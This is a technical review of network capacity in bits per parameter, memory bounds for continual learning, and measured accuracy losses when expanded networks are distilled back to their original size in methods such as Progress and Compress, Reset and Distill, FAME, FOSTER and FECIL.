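Better data and longer training cannot remove a loss caused by limited capacity, so it matters how much a network can hold. Researchers measure capacity in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, and a fact with $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values and takes about 16 bits.

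In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person's details, such as birth date, university and employer, contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They measured each model's errors on the names and details, ignoring the rest of the wording, and calculated the fewest bits the model would need to store to be that accurate.

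Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored a peak of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. They could answer questions about the facts after fine-tuning, so they had not just memorized sentences. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the peak was about 1 bit. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. A student that starts from random weights and sees each old fact only a few times during distillation could therefore store far less than its capacity allows.

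Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits to encode and a string takes 704. If a string can be encoded in 100 bits using a trained model, the model has stored the other 604. The strings have no pattern to learn, so everything stored is memorisation.

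As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total amount of information the network memorized rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They regard their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

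*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but not every measurement falls within it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with another family of transformers and got about 0.78 bits per parameter on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that low-rank updates, one way to expand a model, stored about 2 bits per added parameter in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. That figure is also a lower bound. None of these figures includes the capacity a network needs for skills such as grammar, reasoning or recognising birds.

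An update can also store far less than the parameters allow. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps each weight change within a fixed bound. The method absorbed 3,538 facts when given 10,000, but only about 1,100 (3.7%) when given 30,000. It stored at most 0.003 bits per trainable parameter, far below the parameters' information capacity. Most of the weight changes had reached the edge of their permitted range, where the training signal almost disappears. Someone who saw only the number of facts absorbed could easily mistake this optimisation failure for a full network.

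Distillation may also use more capacity than these estimates suggest, because they count facts with a single right answer, while a student copies the teacher's probabilities for many possible answers. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that in a simple linear model, storing a probability distribution over $k$ answers takes about $k$ times the capacity of storing one answer. If deep networks behave similarly, a small student might do better to copy only the teacher's most likely answers. Consistent with this, Hinton and colleagues' smallest students worked best at moderate temperatures, which give less weight to very unlikely classes, though this may have other causes.

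### When returning to the original size forces a loss

Adila and colleagues' widening method adds about 60% more parameters to a 1-billion-parameter model. At 2 bits per parameter, the original model can hold 2 billion bits and the expanded one about 3.2 billion. Distilling it back to the original size lowers the limit to 2 billion bits again, but information must be lost only if the expanded model holds more than that.

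If the original model holds 1.2 billion bits and the new data add 0.5 billion, the total of 1.7 billion fits within the student's limit of 2 billion, so limited storage cannot explain any loss in compression. If the original already held 1.9 billion bits, the total would be 2.4 billion, and the student would have to drop at least 0.4 billion. That equals the details of about 8.4 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. The required loss would be smaller if the new facts overlapped with old ones or replaced outdated ones. The conclusion also depends on the capacity estimate, since all 2.4 billion bits would fit at 3.6 bits per parameter.

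It is hard to tell how full a working model is. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens that take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Even allowing for repetition in the text, the training data contained far more than the model could memorise, so the model may have little unused capacity.

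However, a full model does not have to lose anything its users would miss. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then relied more on general patterns. The bits that a student drops could encode the exact wording of an obscure web page or a rare but important fact, and we can't tell which by counting bits.

### Lower bounds on memory

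*Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) gives a counting bound on how much a learner must carry from one task to the next. Suppose a network can hold $B$ bits and each of $K$ unrelated tasks needs at least $r$ bits for better-than-chance performance. If $Kr > B$, the network will do no better than chance on at least one task. For example, a network that can hold 2 billion bits could keep at most 200 tasks of 10 million bits each.

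Cheng also proves that information about the first task cannot increase while a network trains only on later, unrelated tasks. Replay avoids this restriction because the network trains on old data again. Cheng lists replay as a way around a combined version of the two results, but replay cannot raise the limit of 200 tasks because the final network still has to fit all the tasks into the same parameters.

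Real tasks are usually related. An image classifier can use the same edge and texture features for birds and dogs, so a hundred classes need much less than a hundred times the capacity of one. Forgetting can also occur long before capacity runs out. Cheng reports that elastic weight consolidation reached only 18.9% accuracy on handwritten digits arriving in five batches. A system with a comparable number of parameters, trained on the batches jointly and able to generate separate weights for each, reached 98.8%. The low score therefore looks like a failure of sequential training, although Cheng attributes it to exhausted capacity.

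Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, define success as meeting a fixed criterion, such as a maximum error, on all tasks so far after every new task, for any sequence of permitted tasks. Suppose a model has one weight, the first task allows any value from 2 to 5, and training sets it to 3. The second task allows values from 4 to 6, so only values from 4 to 5 suit both. A learner that has kept only the number 3 cannot determine that 4.5 suits the first task and 5.5 does not.

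Because the next task could be almost anything, the learner has to remember every kind of solution that remains possible. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory, and prove that finding a solution that suits all tasks is generally NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their argument helps explain why replay often works better than restricting weight changes. Stored examples show roughly which solutions the old tasks allow, while a restriction on the weights relies on an assumption about those solutions. But the proof concerns guaranteed success on nearly unrestricted tasks, so a method could still usually perform well on related ones.

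Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove that a learner can need memory of the order of

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits},$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks, $d$ measures the complexity of the rules to be learned, $b$ is the number of bits needed to describe one input, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error on each task. The learner sees each task once, in order, but may draw as many examples from it as it likes. A single rule fits all the tasks perfectly. The bound applies to a family of rules that they constructed to be hard, so other families may need less.

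That single rule takes only about $db$ bits to write. A small network could therefore hold the final answer, but learning it takes extra memory because of the order in which the data arrive. In the proof, one person has the early tasks, a second has the last task, and a third must answer a test question. The first person does not know which detail the question will concern, so must pass on nearly all the details. Someone who saw all the tasks together could discard most of them.

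Going through the tasks repeatedly greatly reduces the memory required. With $c$ passes, the factor $k/\varepsilon$ falls to about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}$, apart from smaller factors. For 100 tasks and a permitted error of 1%, four passes reduce it from 10,000 to about 100, and eight passes reduce it to about 10. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that replay could bring some of this benefit in practice, but acknowledge that worst-case bounds do not always predict practical progress, especially in machine learning.

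Neither result sets a numerical limit for a particular image classifier or language model. But temporary parameters would not help a learner that faced one, because the bounds apply to what the learner carries from one task to the next. After an expand-then-distill cycle, the added parameters are gone and the learner carries only the compressed model and the replay memory.

### How losses could compound over rounds

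Suppose every round of compression preserves 98% of what the model knew. If each round loses another 2% of what remains, the share left after $n$ rounds is $0.98^n$.

| Rounds | Share left at 98% per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it covers only knowledge that was present from the start. Knowledge added in round 16 has gone through five compressions by the end of round 20, so 90% of it remains. If every round added the same amount of knowledge, the model would retain about 81% of everything added over 20 rounds.

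Real losses need not multiply in this way. Compression may keep failing on the same difficult cases, which the model cannot lose twice, and replay can restore what an earlier round lost. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses linear models that each learn from data generated by their predecessor. The error grows by a roughly constant amount per generation if the generated data replace the originals, but stays bounded if they are added to the originals. For simple linear regression, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) gives the limit as about 1.645 times the first generation's excess error, however many generations follow. That guarantee does not extend to a replay memory of fixed size, because it keeps only a sample of the original data.

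Repeated distillation can also affect some knowledge much more than the rest. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, study a model that repeatedly learns from its own predictions on the same inputs. They break the predictions into components, and each round multiplies a component of strength $d$ by

$$\frac{d}{d+c},$$

where $c$ depends on how closely the model has to fit its targets. If $c$ stayed at 1, a component of strength 999 would keep 99% of its size after ten rounds, while one of strength 4 would keep only 11%. A few rounds can improve accuracy, because the weak components may be mostly noise. Further rounds also remove useful detail, and eventually the predictions collapse to zero. This process has no new data and never returns to the original labels, so it is harsher than a cycle with replay.

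Distillation can also produce gains over several rounds. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that agents with 23 million parameters improved over three generations when each new agent first learned from the previous one and then continued training. The third generation gained less than the second. The student was always the same size as its teacher, so the experiment did not test distilling a larger network into a smaller one.

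If capacity is the main constraint, losses may not appear until the network is full. For example, a model that can hold 2 billion bits might start with 1.2 billion and be taught 0.2 billion bits of unrelated facts each round. It could keep everything for the first four rounds, but from the fifth onwards each round would displace as much as it added. The model could hold at most 63% of everything it had been taught after ten rounds, and 38% after twenty. A developer who measured only the first four rounds might find no loss from compression.

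## Experiments on sequences of separate tasks

The earliest experiments with this approach ran for 50 rounds, which may reveal losses that don't appear in four. Schwarz and colleagues tested Progress and Compress on 50 handwritten alphabets in a row, as well as on Atari games and mazes. Each alphabet, game or maze is a separate task with its own training data, and the aim is a single network that can do all the tasks at the end.

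### Progress and Compress

The network of fixed size, called the knowledge base, holds what the system learned from earlier tasks. A second column with the same architecture, the active column, learns the current one. In the "progress" phase, training leaves the knowledge base frozen, and layer $i$ of the active column combines its own features with those of the knowledge base:

$$h_i = \sigma\big(W_i h_{i-1} + \alpha_i \odot U_i\,\sigma(V_i h^{\text{KB}}_{i-1} + c_i) + b_i\big).$$

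The term $W_i h_{i-1}$ and the bias $b_i$ make up an ordinary layer with activation function $\sigma$. The middle term transforms the knowledge base's features $h^{\text{KB}}_{i-1}$ with the weights $V_i$ and $U_i$ and the bias $c_i$, and multiplies each result by a trainable number in $\alpha_i$. These numbers start between 0 and 0.1, so the old features have little influence until training increases it.

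In the "compress" phase, the knowledge base learns to reproduce the active column's outputs. The same active column then learns the next task, so the system's size stays constant. Schwarz and colleagues add the elastic weight consolidation penalty to the distillation loss to protect the earlier tasks. A constant $\lambda$ and the decay factor $\gamma$ set the penalty's strength.

### Where the penalty comes from

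Elastic weight consolidation starts from Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{T}_k$ for the data of task $k$, then

$$\log p(\theta\,|\,\mathcal{T}_{1:k}) = \log p(\mathcal{T}_k\,|\,\theta) + \log p(\theta\,|\,\mathcal{T}_{1:k-1}) + \text{constant}.$$

The second term on the right describes how probable each setting of the weights is, given the earlier tasks. Using the exact distribution, the network could learn the new task without the old data and lose nothing. The distribution is too complex to compute exactly, so the method approximates it with a bell curve centred on the weights the network had after the earlier tasks. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which is why the penalty uses squared differences.

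The bell curve is narrow for weights that matter and wide for the rest. Its width depends on the Fisher information,

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\,|\,x,\theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right],$$

which is large if a small change to weight $j$ changes the network's outputs a lot. Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 10 and another 0.1, and training moves each by 0.2. With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set to 1, the penalty is half the Fisher value times the squared change, so the first move adds $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ to the loss and the second adds 0.002. Training will therefore prefer to change the second weight. The approximation treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where a change to one weight is harmless only if another changes with it.

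The original method stores a separate centre and a separate set of Fisher values for every earlier task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks. Schwarz and colleagues' online version keeps one centre, the latest weights, and one running total:

$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first task's Fisher values keep 61% of their original weight when the network learns its fiftieth task, compared with 8% with $\gamma = 0.95$. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher values to a common size. Otherwise a game in which the network almost always chooses the same action would get more protection than one in which its choices vary.

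Moving the centre can let forgetting build up over rounds. If the weights drift away from what suited the first task, the next penalty is centred on the drifted weights. Schwarz and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a very small network on five versions of a handwritten-digit task. With only 500 or 1,000 training steps per version, the network retained the earlier versions better under the original method than under the online one.

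### Fifty alphabets

Schwarz and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the fifty alphabets in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, one alphabet at a time, and measured its average accuracy across all of them at the end. They also ran each method through the whole sequence up to five times.

| | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
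| Separate network for each alphabet | 88.34% | – | 5,680,000 |
| Progressive networks | 86.50% | – | 108,000,000 |
| Progress and Compress | 70.32% | 82.84% | 659,000 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 69.99% | 79.15% | 446,000 |
| Original elastic weight consolidation | 67.32% | 75.96% | 11,100,000 |
| Fine-tuning without protection | 26.20% | 60.74% | 217,000 |

After one pass, Progress and Compress leads online elastic weight consolidation by 0.3 percentage points. Results for both methods vary by more than 3 points with the order of the alphabets, so this lead is not evidence that a separate column helps. The 3.7-point lead after five passes is more convincing because the variation falls below 2 points. Schwarz and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise accuracy after five passes, so other settings might have done better after one.

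Progressive networks cannot forget, but they have about 160 times as many parameters as Progress and Compress. They were also slightly less accurate than separate networks. Learning earlier alphabets did not improve any method's accuracy on later ones, although Progress and Compress learned new alphabets faster.

After one pass, Progress and Compress has a final average accuracy 18 points below that of separate networks. This gap includes both the accuracy lost in distillation and whatever the knowledge base later forgot about an alphabet while learning dozens of others. Accuracy on each alphabet just before and just after distillation would separate the two losses, but Schwarz and colleagues do not report it.

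Four more passes through the tasks recovered 12.5 of the 18 points with a knowledge base of the same size. Limited capacity can therefore explain at most about 5.5 points, and the rest must come from the way the network learned the sequence. This fits the theoretical finding that several passes can greatly reduce the memory a learner needs, although a developer who has discarded the old data cannot make a second pass.

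### Atari games

Schwarz and colleagues also measured how earlier games affect the learning of a new one. They trained a network on one to five Atari games and then on another, and compared its score on the last game with that of a network trained only on that game.

| Games learned before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active column, weights reset for each game | 127% | 129% | 125% | 129% | 128% |
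| Active column, weights kept | 131% | 127% | 114% | 106% | 101% |
| Fine-tuning without protection | 117% | 125% | 117% | 105% | 98% |
| Original elastic weight consolidation | 55% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 54% |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 53% | 53% | 49% | 50% | 57% |

A reset active column scored more than a quarter higher than a network trained on the game alone, and it still had this advantage after five earlier games. Without the reset, the advantage disappeared. The networks that learned under the penalty scored about half as much as a network trained on the game alone. Schwarz and colleagues think that penalties accumulated over several tasks restrict the weights too much. But the score had already dropped to 55% of that baseline after one earlier game and fell little further after more, so accumulation cannot fully explain the low scores.

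These figures support giving a new task its own parameters, but they were measured on the active column before distillation. The Omniglot figures were measured on the knowledge base after distillation, so the difference between the two sets reflects different tasks as well as different networks. Schwarz and colleagues plotted the knowledge base's scores on six Atari games over five rounds of visits. It scored clearly higher than the penalty methods on several games and about the same or slightly lower on the others, but the plots do not include the active column's scores.

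### Regularize, Expand and Compress

*Regularize, Expand and Compress* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) widens or deepens the existing network for each new task, using function-preserving expansion, instead of training a second column. A separate controller network proposes several expansions, and the system trains each one and measures its accuracy on validation images from the new task. The controller uses these results to improve its proposals, and the best network becomes the expanded model. A student of the original size then learns from it.

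A modified version of elastic weight consolidation protects the old tasks while the enlarged network learns. It adds one term that encourages consecutive tasks to rely on the same weights and another that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The table gives average accuracy after ten tasks. The first two rows use handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently or the digits rotated by a different angle for each task. In the third row, each task contains ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

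| | Elastic weight consolidation | Modified penalty, no expansion | Modified penalty, expansion and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 84.4% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Rotated digits | 61.4% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.9% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

Most of the improvement over elastic weight consolidation comes from the modified penalty. The last two columns are the more useful comparison because both networks have the same final size and use the same penalty. Expanding and compressing the network added 1.2 to 4.1 points. Adding temporary parameters therefore helped more than compression hurt, though some of the gain may come from trying several networks and keeping the best.

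Zhang and colleagues state that compression causes "negligible performance loss" on old and new tasks, but they do not report the expanded models' accuracy. The net gain of 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 could come from expansion adding 4.1 points and compression losing none, or from expansion adding 10 and compression losing almost 6. They also compare their network with a permanently growing one, which was twice as large and scored higher on a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (0.923 against 0.887). The two methods also train differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to compression alone.

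In the compression step, the student matches the expanded model's logits and the correct labels, but only on images from the new task, and its loss has no term that protects the old tasks. In the shuffled-digit test, images from one task provide little information about how the network handles another. The paper does not explain why the student still retains what it learned on the old tasks. Perhaps it starts from the previous model's weights, which would preserve some of that learning.

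### Reset and Distill

Later work applied the two-network design to robot control. In reinforcement learning, a network called the actor chooses actions and learns from rewards, often helped by a second network, the critic, which estimates future rewards. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) studied negative transfer, where earlier learning makes a new task harder to learn. A network controlling a simulated robot arm could learn to push an object past a wall if it started from random weights, but fine-tuning it on this task failed completely after it had learned to sweep an object into a hole.

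Their method trains an "online" actor and critic from random weights for every task. It then runs the trained actor to collect examples and distils them into an "offline" actor, which has to perform all the tasks. For each earlier task, the system keeps 10,000 situations together with the action probabilities that the online actor gave at the time. Let $\pi_k$ and $\pi_\theta$ be the action probabilities of the online and offline actors. If $\mathcal{D}_k$ holds the new examples and $\mathcal{M}$ the stored ones, the loss is

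$$L_k(\theta) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}_k} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big) + \sum_{(s,\,\pi_i) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_i(\cdot|s)\big) .$$

Progress and Compress protects old tasks by restricting changes to the weights. This method instead trains the student on old situations and the right responses to them. The original teachers provide those responses, so an error the student makes in one round does not become its target in the next.

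Ahn and colleagues compared methods on sequences of eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. Transfer is the success rate just after learning a task minus the success rate of a network trained on that task from scratch. They built an "easy" sequence in which negative transfer is rare and a "hard" one in which it is common. The figures are in percentage points and come from runs with soft actor-critic, a standard training algorithm.

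| | Transfer, easy | Transfer, hard | Forgetting, easy | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −9.6 | −50.0 | 90.0 | 50.4 |
| Progress and Compress | −7.1 | −50.7 | 87.1 | 47.2 |
| ClonEx | −5.7 | −51.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.2 | −4.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

ClonEx trains one network throughout and makes it match stored action probabilities from old tasks. It forgot almost nothing but learned the hard sequence as badly as fine-tuning did. This suggests that in Reset and Distill, the stored examples prevent forgetting and the freshly initialised learner prevents negative transfer.

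Progress and Compress did little better than unprotected fine-tuning here, and far worse than it had on Omniglot. Ahn and colleagues used a penalty strength of 1,000 and do not describe a search for a better one, so the comparison may understate what the method can do. In a test with three tasks, they also found that the active column, even after a reset, struggled with the second task when sideways connections gave it features from the knowledge base. It learned the task only when they removed those connections. On Atari, however, a reset column with the same kind of connections had learned better than a network trained alone, so old features can evidently help or hinder, depending on the tasks.

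The paper does not specify whether the transfer figures describe the online or the offline actor, and they measure the effect of distillation only if they describe the offline one. In that case, distillation lost at most about 4 points on a newly learned task. This is close to a direct measurement, because the online actor always starts from scratch and should do about as well as the from-scratch network in the comparison. The forgetting figures must describe the offline actor, since the online actor loses its weights after every task.

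On the hard sequence, average success also rose as Ahn and colleagues increased the number of new-task examples used for distillation from 10,000 to a million. Varying the stored examples between 1,000 and 10,000 per task made no noticeable difference. Distilling instead from the data the online actor collected while it was still learning sometimes produced a worse student, because those data include situations and actions that do not match the finished actor's behaviour.

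### FAME

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, question whether resetting is always best. Their method, FAME, trains a "fast learner" on each task and distils it into a "meta learner" with the same architecture. Before each task, FAME briefly tries three starting points: the meta learner, the previous fast learner and random weights. It continues from whichever earns the most reward. In a test with repeated games, it chose the meta learner 95% of the time when a game had appeared before, and chose random weights more often when the game was new.

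The meta learner $\pi^M$ minimises its distance from the fast learners of all $k$ tasks so far:

$$\min_{\pi^M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_s \mu_i(s)\, d\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s),\, \pi^M(\cdot|s)\big) .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the fast learner after task $i$, and $\mu_i(s)$ is how often it visits situation $s$, so the meta learner concentrates on situations that matter for the task. Sun and colleagues try two distances $d$. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the system stores situations and actions from every task, and the meta learner trains to make those actions likely. The Wasserstein distance, for their networks, compares the means and spreads of the chosen actions. With this distance, the system stores only situations, so for old tasks the meta learner has to imitate its own previous version.

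Errors did not appear to accumulate over ten Meta-World tasks, although copying a copy in this way could cause them to. The table shows averages over three sequences. The last column is the final success rate plus forgetting, which by Sun and colleagues' definitions equals the average success rate just after learning each task.

| | Final success | Forgetting (points) | Success just after learning |
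|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for every task | 9.3% | 71.0 | 80.3% |
| Progressive networks | 61.9% | 0 | 61.9% |
| FAME, Kullback–Leibler | 73.3% | 7.3 | 80.6% |
| FAME, Wasserstein | 76.7% | 2.3 | 79.0% |

Networks trained from scratch on each task succeeded 80.3% of the time on average. After ten rounds, a single meta learner reached 76.7% or 73.3%, which is 3.6 or 7 points less. That difference includes imperfect distillation, later forgetting and anything that built up over the rounds. If the fast learners did about as well as networks trained from scratch, as their learning curves suggest, compression probably lost no more than a few points in this experiment. On another ten-task sequence, CW10, the same calculation gives 39% for networks trained from scratch and 37% or 34% for the meta learners, but the uncertainties are as large as the differences.

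Progressive networks forgot nothing but scored well below FAME because they learned the tasks less well. In two further tests, FAME averaged 0.96 on variants of the Atari game Space Invaders and 0.90 on variants of Freeway, against 0.61 and 0.39 for progressive networks. The variants of each game share an objective, so these sequences are easier than one of unrelated games.

Old data mattered more for FAME than for Reset and Distill. On simplified Atari games, Sun and colleagues raised the number of stored examples per task from 4,000 to 12,000 (0.8% to 2.4% of the training steps). The average score rose from 14.7 to 18.7 on Space Invaders and from 12.0 to 14.5 on Breakout. The meta learner was the same in both cases, so at least part of the loss in performance with fewer examples came from the distillation data rather than the network's size.

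FAME's store of old examples has a fixed total size, but none of these sequences was long enough to overfill it. In the Meta-World experiments it holds up to 100,000 examples, and ten tasks contribute about 10,000 each. An eleventh task would force the system to discard old examples, and after a hundred tasks, each task would have only about 1,000 left.

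## Image classifiers measured before and after compression

Ferdinand and colleagues measured the accuracy of image classifiers just before and just after compression, for two methods and several datasets, so the accuracy lost in compression can be calculated directly. Their tests are class-incremental, which makes them harder than tests on one alphabet or game at a time.

### A network that never shrinks

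Both methods build on one that does not compress at all. Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, add a complete backbone in every round and freeze all the earlier ones. After round $t$, an image $x$ passes through the backbones $F_1$ to $F_t$, and a classification layer with weights $W_t$ computes the class scores from all their features together:

$$z = W_t\,\big[F_1(x),\,F_2(x),\,\dots,\,F_t(x)\big] .$$

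The new backbone starts as a copy of the previous one. A temporary classifier gives it an additional training task in which all the old classes count as a single category. Ferdinand and colleagues later adopted this task. After training the backbone, Yan and colleagues retrain the classification layer from random weights on an equal number of images per class.

When CIFAR-100 was learned in ten rounds, adding backbones raised accuracy after the last round from 40.8% to 63.1%, and the temporary classifier raised it to 65.3%. To check whether the old features had deteriorated, Yan and colleagues retrained only the classification layer on all the data seen so far, then tested each batch of classes separately. By this measure, accuracy on earlier batches rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points over later rounds, whereas it fell by 3 to 16 points for five methods that keep a single backbone.

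DER still did worse than joint training, averaging 75.4% accuracy over the ten rounds, against 80.4% for a single backbone trained on all the data. This gap exists before any compression. Freezing the backbones preserves the features they learned, so the likely causes are having few old images to train the classification layer and lacking features that separate old classes from new ones.

The drawback is that the network grows by a full backbone each round. Yan and colleagues used ResNet-18 backbones, which have 11.2 million parameters each, so the network has about 112 million after ten rounds and 224 million after twenty. They also tried pruning, which removes channels (groups of features within a layer) that contribute little. Over ten rounds, pruning reduced the average size to 5 million parameters, less than a single full backbone, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points. Over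 twenty rounds, the average size was 7.2 million parameters and average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The pruned network still grows, though, and its size averaged 10.2 million parameters over fifty rounds. *P-SER* (2026), which applies class-incremental learning to radar targets, still gives storage as the main drawback of adding complete backbones.

### Distilling with very few old images

FOSTER (Wang and colleagues) and FECIL (Ferdinand and colleagues) keep a second backbone only during the update, then distil the two backbones into one. Old classes are badly underrepresented in the images available for distillation. By the last of ten rounds on CIFAR-100, each old class has about 22 stored images, compared with 500 for each new class.

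The student can match the teacher on those 22 images and still differ from it on other images of the same class. Images of new classes help less because they show the student little of the variety within an old class. Ferdinand and colleagues therefore expect ordinary distillation to work better for new classes than for old ones. *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency in datasets where some classes are much rarer than others, and adjusts the strength of distillation according to how imbalanced the classes are.

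The extra weight that FOSTER gives rarer classes in the distillation loss depends on an "effective number" of images, which grows more slowly than the actual number $n$:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta} .$$

With $\beta = 0.97$, the value Wang and colleagues mostly use for distillation, the effective number is 33.3 for 500 images and 16.3 for 22 images. If the weights are inversely proportional to $E_n$, an old class gets about twice the weight of a new one. This offsets only a small part of the 23-fold difference in images, because each additional image of a class is assumed to add less information than the one before.

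Wang and colleagues compared the weighted loss with ordinary distillation in a test that starts with 50 classes and adds ten in each of five rounds, and the weighted loss did better throughout. However, weighting cannot supply information that the stored images lack. In the same test, storing 200 images per class instead of 5 raised FOSTER's accuracy after the last round from 53.5% to 71.4%. The network was the same size in both cases, so its capacity cannot explain the lower score. The extra images help during both expansion and compression, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

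FECIL instead changes the images. For each training image $x_i$, it draws a stored old image $x_j$ and pastes a rectangle from it into $x_i$:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j .$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The teacher scores the composite image, and the student learns to match those scores. Without compositing, old classes make up 29% of the training images in the tenth round. The rectangle covers half the image on average, so compositing can raise the old classes' share of the total image area to as much as 64%.

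Ferdinand and colleagues think the main benefit comes from images that combine an old class and a new one, because the student learns from them where the teacher's boundary between the two classes lies. It is less clear how many of these images are useful, because under their settings about two-thirds of the random draws assign more than 90% of the area to one of the two images. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the smaller part may then be too small to recognise.

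Uneven data also distort the classification layer. The weights for new classes tend to become larger than those for old ones, which raises the scores of the new classes. FECIL corrects this after both expansion and compression by multiplying the new classes' weights by

$$\frac{\text{average size of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{average size of the new classes' weight vectors}} .$$

This makes the scores comparable again, but it cannot restore features that the student's backbone failed to learn.

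### The cost of a single compression

The table gives the last-round accuracy that Ferdinand and colleagues measured for both methods. ImageNet-1000 contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 classes.

| | FOSTER, expanded | FOSTER, compressed | FECIL, expanded | FECIL, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 rounds | 68.96% | 68.68% | 71.52% | 69.35% |
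| CIFAR-100, 10 rounds | 62.03% | 62.08% | 67.31% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 rounds | 57.30% | 57.67% | 61.51% | 60.41% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then 5 rounds | 66.14% | 66.36% | 68.23% | 66.53% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then 10 rounds | 58.90% | 59.07% | 61.30% | 60.63% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 rounds | 67.08% | 66.70% | 69.25% | 68.41% |
| ImageNet-1000, 10 rounds | 58.53% | 58.16% | 61.23% | 60.40% |

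Compression halves the network, from about 22.4 to 11.2 million parameters in the ImageNet-100 test. The largest drop in accuracy in the table is 2.2 points. FOSTER's compressed model did slightly better than its expanded model in four of the seven tests, but by at most 0.4 points. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the gain of 0.05 points after ten rounds amounts to five images. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three class orders, and Ferdinand and colleagues do not report how much the results varied. FOSTER's compression reduced accuracy little or not at all in the last round, but the small gains are not good evidence that it helps. The two models could also have equal accuracy without being right about the same images.

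*Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) lists larger apparent gains for another method, BEEF. On ImageNet-100 learned in ten rounds, BEEF scored 71.1% with compression and 68.8% without it. When the first round contained 50 classes, the scores were 74.6% and 71.0%. However, according to the paper, the compressed version also included data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and different memory management, so these gains may come entirely from those other changes.

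A model that loses little accuracy in compression isn't necessarily accurate. After ten rounds, compression lowered FECIL's accuracy by 1.2 points and didn't lower FOSTER's. FECIL's compressed model was still 4 points more accurate, because its expanded model was over 5 points better. A weaker teacher may also be easier for a student to match.

The last round is not always typical, either. A method's average drop in accuracy over all rounds is its average accuracy before compression minus its average accuracy after. Assuming the first round involves no compression, FECIL lost about 1.1 points per compression on CIFAR-100, whether the classes arrived in 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and FOSTER lost 0.6 to 0.7. FOSTER lost nothing in the tenth round, so it must have lost more in some earlier rounds.

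The measured loss also depends on how accuracy is scored. On ImageNet-1000, compression lowered FECIL's last-round accuracy by 0.8 points when only the model's first choice counted, and by 1.5 points when Ferdinand and colleagues accepted any answer with the right class among the model's five most likely. Compression apparently damaged the model's ranking of alternatives more than its first choice.

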